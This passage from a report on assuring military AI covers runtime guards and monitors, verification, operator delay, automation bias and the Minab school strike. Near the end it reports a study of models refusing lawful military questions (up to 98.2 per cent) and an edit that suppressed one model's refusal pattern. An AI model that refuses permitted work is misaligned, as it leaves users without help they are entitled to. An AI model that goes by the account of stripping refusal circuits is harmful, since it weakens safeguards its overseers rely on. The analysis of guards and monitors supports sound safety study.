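Engineers can sometimes adjust for new conditions. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, used the network's own guesses as provisional labels for unlabelled images from the new setting. On handwritten digits and small everyday photographs, this reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger sets of possible labels. A larger set is more likely to contain the right label, but a commander can do less with "tank, lorry or bus" than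 with "tank". The theory also assumes a limit on how much the images have changed, which an enemy has no reason to stay within.

### Giving the error bounds to a verifier

Conformal prediction can supply a limit on a camera's error, which closed-loop verification otherwise lacks. The verifier can then work out everywhere the vehicle could go without a model of every pixel, by treating the reported position as the true one plus an error of at most, say, 4 metres.

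A single limit on the camera's error for the whole journey is looser than necessary wherever the camera is accurate. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets a different limit for each region. A drone's limit might be 1 metre in the open and 6 metres near trees. If the limits for three regions fail on at most 1, 1 and 3 per cent of journeys, all three hold on at least 95 per cent of journeys, so the verifier's result holds with at least 95 per cent probability.

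The team tested this on two simulated systems, neither of them military. In one, a network used blurred camera images to locate an underpowered car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In the other, a one-tenth-scale racing car used lidar to take a corner. Each test used 4,000 runs, half to set the limits and half to check them. The table compares the method with an existing one that sets a different limit for each moment instead of each place. Smaller sets mean a more precise prediction of where the car could be.

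| Test | Limits set by | Total size of predicted sets | Runs within the limits | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | place | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Hill | time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Corner | place | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Corner | time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

The new method made the sets about a fifth smaller on the hill but took five times as long. On the corner, the sets were nearly the same size, though the verifier could guarantee about a centimetre more clearance from the wall. The corner lasts five seconds, so engineers would run this check before a mission.

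Geng and colleagues present the blurred images as a test under changed conditions, but the conditions changed only for the network, which had trained without the blur. The runs used to set the limits had the same blur as the runs used to check them. The experiment therefore shows that a verifier can allow for a known weakness in a camera, but it didn't test what happens when an enemy introduces a new one.

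### Jamming and the evidence from Ukraine

Guards that need no image recognition can still lose their bearings. A geofence guard usually relies on satellite navigation, and an enemy can jam it, which blocks the signal, or spoof it, which supplies a false one. After jamming, an aircraft can estimate its position from its own accelerometers, but small errors build up quickly. With a constant acceleration error b of 0.01 m/s²,

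position error after t seconds = ½ × b × t²

The position error is 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five. The guard can allow for this by moving its fence inwards as time passes. Spoofing is harder to handle because the receiver still reports a precise but false position. A guard that relies on that position could steer the aircraft across the real boundary while showing it inside.

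There are few public results from tests under jamming. Dunlap and colleagues' spacecraft guard failed when its position data was noisy, but that noise came from ordinary measurement error in a laboratory.

The war in Ukraine ought to provide much better evidence, since jamming is a main reason for putting recognition software on small attack drones there. Typically, an operator picks a target on the video feed, and the software tracks it and steers the drone over the last stretch if the radio link drops. This use is well established, but its performance is poorly documented. Public claims come mostly from developers, officials and videos of successful strikes, and no independent record of all launches seems to be available as of December 2026.

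Without the number of launches, the videos are weak evidence of reliability. Eighty filmed hits would be an 80 per cent success rate if there were 100 launches, but 10 per cent if there were 800. A fair comparison with manually flown drones would also need similar targets, weather and jamming, because units may save the more expensive drones for particular missions. Even a good hit rate would mainly show how well the software tracks a target. It would not show that the software could find a tank by itself or tell it from a tractor, because a person had already chosen the target.

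### How each approach fails

A sensor that stops working and a sensor that reports something false cause different failures.

| Approach | The sensor stops working | The sensor reports something false |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Covered only if the model includes a failed sensor | Silent: the proof holds for a world that isn't there |
| Runtime guard | Switches to the backup, or hands over to a pilot | Silent if the guard uses the same reading |
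| Hybrid planner | Stops, if perception can report "unknown" | Silent: a correct plan from false facts |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | Withholds the label or asks a person | Silent if the decoy looks familiar |
| Conformal prediction | Gives a wide range, if designed to adapt to poor input | Silent: the stated rate stays at 90 per cent |
| Testing | Known only if the trials included it | Silent until somebody notices |

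Audit records don't prevent any of these failures, though they may help investigators find the cause.

Zheng and colleagues would make more of the failures visible by having a recogniser pass on its uncertainty, the evidence for its label and the conditions in which the label should be reliable. If those conditions don't hold, it should report "unknown" instead of presenting the label as fact. The search drone's list would then mark the area around a doubtful building as unclear instead of omitting the building, and the planner could avoid that area. This would improve how the system handles fog, dirt and broken cameras. A convincing decoy would still get through, because it wouldn't raise the recogniser's uncertainty.

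Stopping isn't always safe either. Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco has reported dozens of cases in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews. A ground vehicle that halts whenever it sees something strange would let an enemy block a road with a few odd objects.

A system can hand over control only if a person is able to take it. A jammer that cuts off satellite navigation may also cut the radio link, so a drone can lose track of its position and lose contact with its operator at the same time. Its designers have to decide before take-off what it will do if that happens. For an armed drone, the safest choice is usually to hold fire and fly home, but it may not find its way without satellite navigation.

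## What assurance costs in performance

A drone that flies home whenever it cannot reliably determine its position meets its guarantee but abandons the mission. Commanders who expect this to happen often may see assurance as reducing capability. Engineers who build guards reply that nobody would let most learned controllers fly without one, so a guarded system should be compared with one that never flies. The X-62A supports their argument, because its AI agents could fly only with a trusted guard and a safety pilot to back them up.

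The loss in performance also depends on what counts as success. In the simulated evacuation trial, the guard cut deliveries from 100 to 85 per cent but raised deliveries that broke no rule from 23 to 85 per cent.

Besides reducing task performance, assurance takes computing time, engineers' labour and rework after each update. Reducing one of these often increases another.

### Training 880 agents with and without guards

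*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) measured how a guard affects an agent trained with it. An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to find out what each contributes. The team, from Vanderbilt University, the Air Force Research Laboratory and Parallax Advanced Research, trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 arrangements. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights.

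The agents learned to balance a pendulum or to dock a simulated spacecraft, in two or three dimensions. Docking meant coming within 20 metres of another craft at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The main safety rule was a speed limit that tightened on the way in:

speed limit = 0.2 + 0.00205 × distance

This allows about 0.41 m/s at 100 metres and 0.24 m/s at 20 metres.

The docking tests used four guard designs. Two switched to a backup controller, and two adjusted the agent's command as little as possible. One guard of each type used a safe set that engineers had worked out in advance, while the other simulated the backup manoeuvre as it went along. Agents trained in one of five ways:

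- with no guard;
- with no guard and a penalty for breaking a limit;
- with a guard;
- with a guard and a penalty each time it intervened;
- with a guard whose corrections the agent treated as its own choices.

The team also compared two learning algorithms. PPO learns only from what the current version of the agent does, while SAC reuses older experience and puts more weight on trying unfamiliar actions.

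After training, each agent made 100 test runs with the guard on and 100 with it off. The table shows how often PPO-trained agents docked successfully in two dimensions. Each percentage covers 1,000 runs.

| Guard in training | No penalty, guard on | No penalty, guard off | Penalty, guard on | Penalty, guard off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, precomputed | 85% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
| Switching, simulated | 92% | 34% | 73% | 46% |
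| Adjusting, precomputed | 96% | 23% | 93% | 80% |
| Adjusting, simulated | 96% | 19% | 95% | 77% |

Many of these agents came to depend on their guards. Without a penalty, three of the four designs produced agents that docked well with the guard on and usually failed with it off. A penalty reduced this dependence but didn't always remove it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a guard always carries a risk of dependence, and that the random seed partly determines whether a particular agent becomes dependent.

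Agents can also dock successfully while flying unsafely. Those trained with the precomputed switching guard and no penalty docked in 83 per cent of runs after the guard was removed, but they broke a limit on about two thirds of the time steps. Agents trained with both the guard and a penalty broke a limit about once per run, compared with around 150 times per run for penalised agents from the other three designs.

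In three dimensions, dependence was less common. Penalised agents from three of the designs docked in 89 to 93 per cent of runs without their guards, about as often as with them. The fourth design, the simulated adjusting guard, showed that a badly fitted guard can make a competent controller fail. Agents trained without it docked in 80 per cent of runs on their own but in only 3 per cent when the team switched it on, because it intervened at every step.

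Hamilton and colleagues judge the precomputed switching guard best for learning. It intervenes only at the last moment, so the agent gathers more varied experience, whereas an adjusting guard steers the agent away from the limits early. Agents trained with adjusting guards often had their first successes sooner but took longer to learn to fly well. Treating the guard's corrections as the agent's own choices worked very badly with PPO, and agents trained that way docked in at most 3 per cent of runs.

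The most consistent arrangement overall used a penalty for breaking limits and no guard. This is striking because the team builds guards, but the result comes from simulation, where a crash does no damage.

These rankings have two weaknesses. Four groups of agents trained in two dimensions with a penalty and no guard should have performed alike, but their success rates with the guard off were 68, 69, 76 and 93 per cent. A gap of 10 or 20 points between designs could therefore be chance, although a fall from 96 to 23 per cent could hardly be. The docking results are also weak evidence that PPO gains more than SAC from a guard. SAC agents docked in at most 6 per cent of the two-dimensional runs, partly because the developers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind.

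### Switching and adjusting on the same task

The same experiment compared the two types of guard on agents that had trained without either. In two dimensions, the precomputed switching guard made about one large correction per run, while the adjusting guard made about 135 small ones. Success rates on this task were almost the same, at 67 and 68 per cent respectively.

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) found that all four designs kept a docking spacecraft safe in real time. It recommended switching where computing power is limited, and a precomputed safe set wherever engineers can define one. Simulated guards need more care, because Hobbs and colleagues found that, on a simple moving mass, the backup path of a simulated switching guard broke the limit. They suggested adding a buffer, which makes the guard act earlier and so reduces the controller's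 freedom.

### What later work changes

The 2022 study left open whether a guard must reduce performance if it stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that a perfect guard does not reduce performance in the long run. A perfect guard blocks every action that could take the system out of the largest possible safe set and allows all others.

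Such a guard does not change the actions of a controller that would stay in the safe set on its own, so the best safe controller is still available to an agent training behind the guard. No guarded agent can beat that controller, because the guard lets only safe actions through. With enough training, the guarded agent therefore approaches the performance of the best safe controller.

The theorem compares the agent with the best controller that obeys the limits, and that controller may perform worse than the best one without limits. Even a perfect guard would stop an aircraft from diving below its altitude limit to escape a missile. The loss in performance then comes from the limit, so improving the guard can't remove it.

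Oh and colleagues tested a guard that simulated a safe stop before allowing each action. In tests on a simulated car, with five random seeds, it prevented every violation during training, and the guarded agents matched or beat the scores of unguarded ones. When the task was to circle quickly inside a walled square, the guarded agents also learned faster because they spent less time hitting walls. The researchers recommend keeping the guard on after training, so their result gives no assurance about an agent that has to operate without it.

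*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in a game between two four-legged robots. Each robot tried to reach the other's end of a small field, and lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Agents that trained and played with the same guard won 76.5 per cent of simulated games, compared with 56 per cent for the best of the eight alternatives.

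Four of those alternatives had trained without the guard and received it only for the games. The guard made them safer by up to 22 percentage points but changed their win rates by no more than 7.4 points in either direction. Wu and colleagues explain that an agent unfamiliar with its guard keeps proposing unsafe moves, so the guard keeps interrupting it.

The loss in performance was larger in a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender. Adding the guard late lowered one method's win rate from 68 to 46 per cent and another's from 63 to 50 per cent, though both methods' results varied a lot between training runs. Agents that had trained with the guard had a win rate of 77.5 per cent.

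Training with the guard also made the agents harder to exploit, which matters more to an armed force than winning an average game. Against these agents, the strongest opponent in the simulated pool won 11 percentage points more games than it lost, compared with 54 to 75 points against the alternatives. However, the guard was a learned approximation, and the agents still broke a safety rule in about 10 per cent of games. In real-world trials against a human, the robot succeeded 70 per cent of the time, but there were only ten trials in each role.

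*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also found that including the guard in training improved final performance with the guard on and reduced rapid switching. The later studies revise the advice from 2022. Hamilton and colleagues ranked agents mainly by how they performed without a guard, which favours penalties. If an aircraft always flies with its guard on, it is better to measure how the agent and guard perform together.

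A controller's dependence on its guard still matters because the guard may not cover the whole flight, as with Auto GCAS. A sensible developer would train the controller with its guard, penalise interventions, and test it with the guard disabled.

### Training a network so that a proof succeeds

Proving something about an existing network doesn't change its performance. If the proof fails or takes too long and developers retrain the network to make it easier to verify, performance drops.

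Ordinary training reduces the error on each image. Provably robust training also reduces an upper bound on the error over every image within a small distance of that one. Suppose a network scores "tank" 3 points above "lorry", but the verifier can prove only that the lead stays between −1 and 7 when each pixel may change slightly. Training then adjusts the weights until the lower bound is above zero. This favours networks whose neurons rarely change state, which are easier to bound but worse at fine distinctions.

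*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2024) reported results close to the best at the time. The table shows them rounded.

| Images | Change allowed in each pixel | Correct on unchanged images | Provably correct under any allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 shades in 255 | 80% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 shades in 255 | 54% | 35% |
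| TinyImageNet | 1 shade in 255 | 38% | 26% |

CIFAR-10 consists of tiny photographs in ten classes, and a good ordinary network labels about 95 per cent of them correctly. At two shades, robust training roughly quadruples the errors on unchanged images, from 5 to 20 in every 100. Newer methods may have narrowed the gap, but robust training still looks like a poor choice for a target recogniser because the proof wouldn't cover netting or paint. It may be worthwhile for a small controller with a few numerical inputs, where bounded sensor error is a realistic threat.

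### How computing time turns into lost performance

A runtime monitor that takes longer to compute its decision has to switch to the backup controller earlier. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of deciding when to switch from an experimental controller to a backup. One simulated the aircraft's next moves, another used reachability analysis to bound them, and the third was a neural network trained to use the experimental controller as much as possible without breaking a safety rule.

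In one test, an aircraft followed a leader around buildings and terrain. On a laptop-class processor, the average decision took 361 milliseconds by simulation, 193 by reachability and 4 with the neural network. The experimental controller was in use about 66 per cent of the time with simulation, 65 per cent with reachability and 89 per cent with the neural network. With four followers, reachability took 876 milliseconds.

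In the earlier example, an aircraft descending at 100 metres per second loses 19 metres of height during a 193-millisecond delay and 88 metres during an 876-millisecond delay. The guard has to add that height to its safety margin, so slower computing leaves the controller less usable airspace.

The fast switch is a neural network, and its guarantee holds only if training found the best possible policy, which cannot be assumed. It broke no safety rule in 100 varied scenarios of each type, but by the 3/n rule that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. It was also more cautious than reachability in two of the five types. In one of them, it used the experimental controller 53 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for reachability.

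Even a sound guard can reduce performance unnecessarily. If it requires that the backup controller be able to recover from every state, it will block manoeuvres that the experimental controller would have completed safely on its own. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes much the same trade-off, in which calculating the safe set in flight takes computing time and fixing it in advance reduces performance.

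### Labour and rework

Precomputed safe sets run fast and seem to help learning, but engineers have to derive them first. Hamilton and colleagues note that such a set is hard to define without making it too conservative. Miller and colleagues derived an exact recoverable set only for their simplest scenario, one car following another. Simulated guards don't require this work, but they use computing time on every flight.

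Published figures on labour are rare. The seL4 kernel proof covered roughly 435 lines of code per person-year, including the work on reusable tools. Applying this rate to a guard would be misleading, because a guard may be much smaller but needs a model of an aircraft.

The clearest advantage of guards is that their safety argument still holds after the controller is retrained. Oh and colleagues point out that one guard can serve any number of controllers as long as the vehicle and its limits stay the same. But the robot games suggest that a controller's skill may depend on the particular guard it trained with, so changing the guard could mean retraining the controller.

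### The approaches side by side

The table collects figures from the studies discussed so far. A dash means that those studies give no figure for that cost, though other studies may have measured it.

| Approach | What is guaranteed | Main assumptions | Largest system shown | Task cost | Computing cost | To redo after an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A property holds for every input in a region | The model, environment and rounding match reality | Image classifier with 138 million weights | None for an existing network; about 15 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 after robust training at 2 shades | Under 2 minutes per ACAS Xu question | The whole proof |
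| Vehicle guard | The vehicle stays within written limits | Accurate model and position; the guard runs on time | F-16 (the X-62A) | From 22 points lower to 8 points higher in win rate when added late, in robot games | 1 to 876 milliseconds per decision | Performance tests; the guard too if the vehicle or limits change |
| Agent monitor | No checked action breaks an encoded order | Every action passes through the check; records are accurate | Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 points fewer evacuation deliveries; 3 to 4 points more retail tasks completed within the rules | 5 millionths of a second per event | Performance tests; the rules if orders or tools change |
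| Hybrid design | The explicit part obeys its rules | The learned part supplies correct facts | GURU, for engineering simulations | 1.4 to 2.4 points of accuracy lost on aircraft images; 13 points gained on one GURU measure | — | Tests of the learned part; the proof if the explicit part changes |
| Testing | The failure rate is below a limit, at a stated confidence | Future cases resemble the tests | Maven, a fielded targeting system | None in use, but fielding waits for results | — (30,000 clean trials to show 1 in 10,000) | New trials, or a side-by-side comparison |
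| Audit record | Others can detect later changes to it | The recorder captured the truth; somebody else holds a seal | Model with 400 billion weights (FlashProve) | None from hashing; whole-number models may give different answers | Little for hashing; 41 to 94 times ordinary running for the newest full proofs | A new fingerprint or commitment |

Ranking the rows by performance loss would be a mistake, because 15 points of image accuracy, 15 points of delivered records and 22 points of robot victories have no common scale. The rows also offer different guarantees. An audit record barely affects the mission, but it can't replace a guard because it doesn't prevent anything. A real system would probably combine methods from several rows, and their performance losses might overlap or add up.

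### A trial that could compare them

A fair comparison needs one task that exercises all six approaches. Teams could receive the same drone, recogniser and staff agent, with the same orders to search a valley, report any tanks, stay out of an ally's airspace, and release no information to a partner who isn't cleared for it. Each team would add its own form of assurance within a fixed budget of labour and computing. Another team would add no assurance, as a baseline.

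Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *RTAEval*, offer a starting point for the flying part. Their software runs different guards through the same scenarios and records decision time, distance from danger, the number of switches and how long each controller was in charge. It doesn't cover perception, written orders or audit, so the organisers would have to add:

- the share of missions completed without breaking an order, with missed tanks and false reports counted separately;
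- the engineering hours needed to make the first assurance claim;
- the hours needed to restore that claim after the organisers replace the recogniser's weights;
- the same missions with jamming and decoys that the teams haven't seen;
- the share of staged incidents that outside investigators can reconstruct correctly.

The organisers should also guard against comparisons that unfairly favour one method. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies of safe learning, they found that in some, the proposed method had been given easier starting positions or more careful tuning than its rivals. Correcting for this removed almost all the claimed improvements. Every team in the trial would therefore need the same starting conditions and tuning effort, several independently trained versions of each system, and tests with the assurance switched off.

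Detecting a drop in mission success from 80 to 75 per cent would take roughly 1,000 simulated missions per team, and more if the trained versions differ as much as the docking agents did. Live flights could then check a small sample.

The trial would measure performance losses in common units, but a single ranking would also require weights. A commander evacuating casualties might accept ten lost searches to prevent one border violation, while the ally whose border it is might accept a hundred. Publishing the results separately would let each apply their own weights.

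## Whether operators stay in command

Most of the methods compared so far end by handing control or a decision to a person. The X-62A's safety trips return the aircraft to a pilot, the evacuation guard refers doubtful actions to an operator, and a signed approval implies that the officer could have refused. If that person can't change the outcome, the handover does little more than add their name to the record.

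It isn't always obvious who is in control of a weapon. Schraagen, in *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, points out that several people share control at different stages of choosing and attacking a target, some of them before anyone activates a weapon. He also describes a disagreement over whether to require human "judgment", as Directive 3000.09 does, or "control", which Human Rights Watch prefers because it covers the physical act as well as the decision. An officer with judgment but not control can correctly decide that a strike is wrong and still have no way to prevent it.

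"In command" is too vague to test, but it breaks down into four abilities that testers can measure separately.

| The operator can | How to test it |
|---|---|
| State an intent that the system follows | Give lawful orders, including unusual and revised ones, and count how many it carries out as meant |
| Know what it is doing | Pause an exercise without warning, blank the screen, and ask what the system is doing and what it will do next |
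| Correct it | Plant errors in its recommendations and count how many the operator catches and fixes |
| Stop it in time | Create a reason to stop at a random moment and time how long the system takes to stop |

### When a stop command arrives too late

Suppose a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it, attacks a tank at 60 metres per second. An operator is watching its video. A bus pulls up beside the tank when the munition is 600 metres away, which leaves 10 seconds. Four delays use up most of that time (the figures are illustrative):

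| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | She notices the bus in the video | 3.0 s |
| Link | The video reaches her, and later her command reaches the munition | 1.4 s |
| Human reaction | She decides to stop the attack and presses the button | 1.5 s |
| Actuation | The munition steers far enough away to miss | 2.0 s |
| Total | | 7.9 s |

The munition misses the bus with 2.1 seconds to spare. The shortest distance at which a stop still works is

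speed × total delay = 60 × 7.9 = 474 m

If the bus appears when the munition is 400 metres away, the munition hits 6.7 seconds later, 1.2 seconds before the stop takes effect. This happens even though the button and the link work and the operator does nothing wrong.

If the operator supervises four munitions and takes 6 seconds to notice the bus, the total time rises to 10.9 seconds, and the bus would have to appear at least 654 metres away. A link twice as fast would save only 0.7 seconds. Giving each operator more munitions to supervise can therefore add more delay than a faster link removes.

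Designers can reverse the default so that the munition continues only while the operator keeps confirming the attack. A lost link then ends the attack instead of letting it continue, though the operator reacts no faster. But an enemy can also stop every attack by jamming the link, so units would be tempted to switch the feature off.

Testers should report the longest delays as well as the average. If the total delay averages 7.9 seconds but exceeds 10 seconds for one stop in twenty, that stop fails even when the bus appears at 600 metres.

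Reaction time also limits an officer's control over a decision-support agent. If the agent makes a tool call every 2 seconds and the officer needs 10 seconds to read, understand and react, it completes about five more calls before she stops it. Stopping it also doesn't recall a casualty record it has already sent. The remedy is to hold irreversible actions for approval, which is useful only if the approver can spot a bad one.

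### Why people approve mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to miss problems because the machine raised no alert (omission errors) and to follow bad advice despite evidence against it (commission errors).

In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Half had a computer aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students working without it. Students followed the aid's wrong advice about 65 per cent of the time, although it contradicted gauges they had been told were always right. The participants weren't trained crew, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a military staff would perform, but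 the gap is large enough to take seriously.

In a 2024 study closer to military work, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off as knowledge increased. This suggests a short introductory course could make operators worse at checking AI advice, though the participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers.

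A person and a machine working together can do worse than the better of them would alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.39). Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task and to worsen them when the AI was better. A force that adds a human check to an accurate recogniser may therefore identify targets less accurately. It may still want the check, since the person can have information about the target that the recogniser lacks.

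### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

The usual proposal for helping operators catch errors is to have the system explain itself. Schraagen adopts a common definition of explainability as the ability to give "details or reasons" that make a system's functioning clear or easy to understand. An explanation can meet that definition without improving the operator's decisions.

Suppose officers review 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong. A decision is correct if the officer accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one.

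| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 85 |
| Persuasive explanation | 84 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 85 |
| Helpful explanation | 84 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 92 |

The persuasive explanation raises acceptance from 85 to 93 recommendations without improving the total, and nearly doubles the number of bad strikes operators approve. A developer who measured only acceptance would choose it over the helpful explanation.

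In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI when they make its answers much easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues at Stanford tested this in 2023 on 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. In hard mazes, which took real effort to solve unaided, a simple explanation that exposed the AI's mistakes reduced overreliance. In easy mazes, it made little difference.

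Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and two colleagues at Harvard, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An armed force that chooses the interface its operators like best may therefore get one that does less to prevent overreliance.

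None of these tasks resembles choosing a target under fire, but they do suggest that an officer's screen should show weaknesses in the evidence that she can investigate, such as "image seven years old, no later check", and not just reasons to approve a strike, such as "inside a naval compound".

### The pace of the Iran campaign

The 2026 war with Iran is the largest public case of officers quickly approving AI-assisted targets. According to War on the Rocks, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude inside the Maven targeting system to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US forces made 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. Project Maven has since claimed a capacity of 5,000 targets a day, and intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

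A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If each needs 20 minutes of one officer's attention, that is 333 hours of work, enough for about 28 officers on twelve-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could manage. At 1,000 targets an hour, the same work would take 333 officers working at once. The 86-second average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target, because staffs prepare many targets before a war starts.

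The share of suggestions that officers rejected would be more informative, but it does not seem to be public. Reports put the number of targets suggested and the number struck on the first day at about 1,000 each, but these may not be the same targets. If officers rejected almost nothing, either the suggestions were excellent or officers barely checked them. Planting errors among the suggestions and counting how many officers caught would show which explanation was right.

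The software does more than sort images. Gregory Allen, who helped write the Pentagon's AI policy, told ABC News that such a model can almost write "the first draft of the intelligence report" and recommend which aircraft or artillery should strike (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). President Trump has said he wouldn't let AI make lethal decisions, but Senator Kirsten Gillibrand complained at an April hearing that she had not heard the same commitment from Hegseth. Even with that commitment, a person could make every final decision and still just approve what the model drafted.

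### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US forces mistakenly struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, a girls' school in Minab, southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 157 to at least 175, most of them children.

The physical facts are the best established. According to satellite analysis described in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had been inside the installation's compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website.

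Several news organisations give consistent accounts of how the building became a target, but these rely largely on people familiar with an inquiry that the Pentagon hasn't published. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Commanders can order a separate check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone did so here.

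AI's role is disputed. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since built tools that look for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed.

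If the officials are right, staff made an omission error like those in Skitka's experiment, taking the absence of a warning to mean that somebody had checked. Former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame because the data were stale. The two accounts can both be true, since people maintained the data and decided how far to trust the software.

A stronger allegation is that Maven recommended the school as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes this to Bloomberg and adds that the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, though this is his opinion and not evidence from the inquiry. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided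 to attack a school.

In March, more than 120 House Democrats sent a letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*, asking whether AI-assisted targets went through human review "and at what point". That is the right question, because an officer who reviewed the target using the same outdated entry would have had little chance of correcting the error. A UN fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime, though its report isn't binding.

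The issue returned to Congress on 16 September, at a hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The experiments on automation bias support that warning. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon or a supplier, so the hearing was unlikely to reveal much about what happened inside Central Command.

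### Matching a system to its commander

Better checking helps an operator correct a system, but a system that followed her intent from the start would help her more. Building one is difficult when the right choice depends on who is deciding. For example, two experienced medics with one helicopter may disagree about whether to send it for the most badly wounded casualty or for the two most likely to survive.

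DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, deals with decisions of this kind, starting with battlefield triage. Researchers identify attributes that influence people's choices, measure them by presenting people with scenarios, and build algorithms that make choices like those of a person with a given profile. They then test whether people are more willing to delegate decisions to an algorithm whose profile matches their own.

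Brian Hu and colleagues at the software company Kitware published 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and whether a casualty's own conduct should affect priority. They steered language models by describing the desired attribute in the prompt and combining several sampled answers. With only about ten scenarios per attribute, the tests can show that steering is possible, but not that a model would continue to reflect the desired attribute throughout a long and chaotic evacuation.

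Willingness to delegate is also an incomplete measure of success. An algorithm matched to a reckless commander's preferences will make reckless choices, and she may be more willing to delegate to it as a result. It will also be worse at catching mistakes that stem from those preferences. Matching makes most sense after other rules have removed the unlawful options and only defensible ones remain.

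### Models that refuse lawful requests

A system also fails to follow its operator's intent if it refuses to act. Companies train language models to decline requests about weapons or violence, which are routine subjects for a soldier. In 2026 Jack FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models, tested 34 models on legitimate military questions written by Army and special forces veterans. The worst refused 98.2 per cent of them. Some also gave evasive answers, in up to 21.3 per cent of cases.

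The team then altered one military model to suppress the internal pattern associated with refusing. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its scores on other military tasks fell by about 2 per cent. EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models are unsuitable, but the results vary enough that any buyer should run such a test.

FitzGerald and colleagues argue for zero refusals, which seems reasonable for a reference tool. But in an agent that can act, this removes one obstacle to carrying out an unlawful order, so a headquarters would need a safeguard outside the model to enforce written rules.

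### Anthropic, the Pentagon and whose requirements apply

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is about who may write those rules. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In late February and early March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

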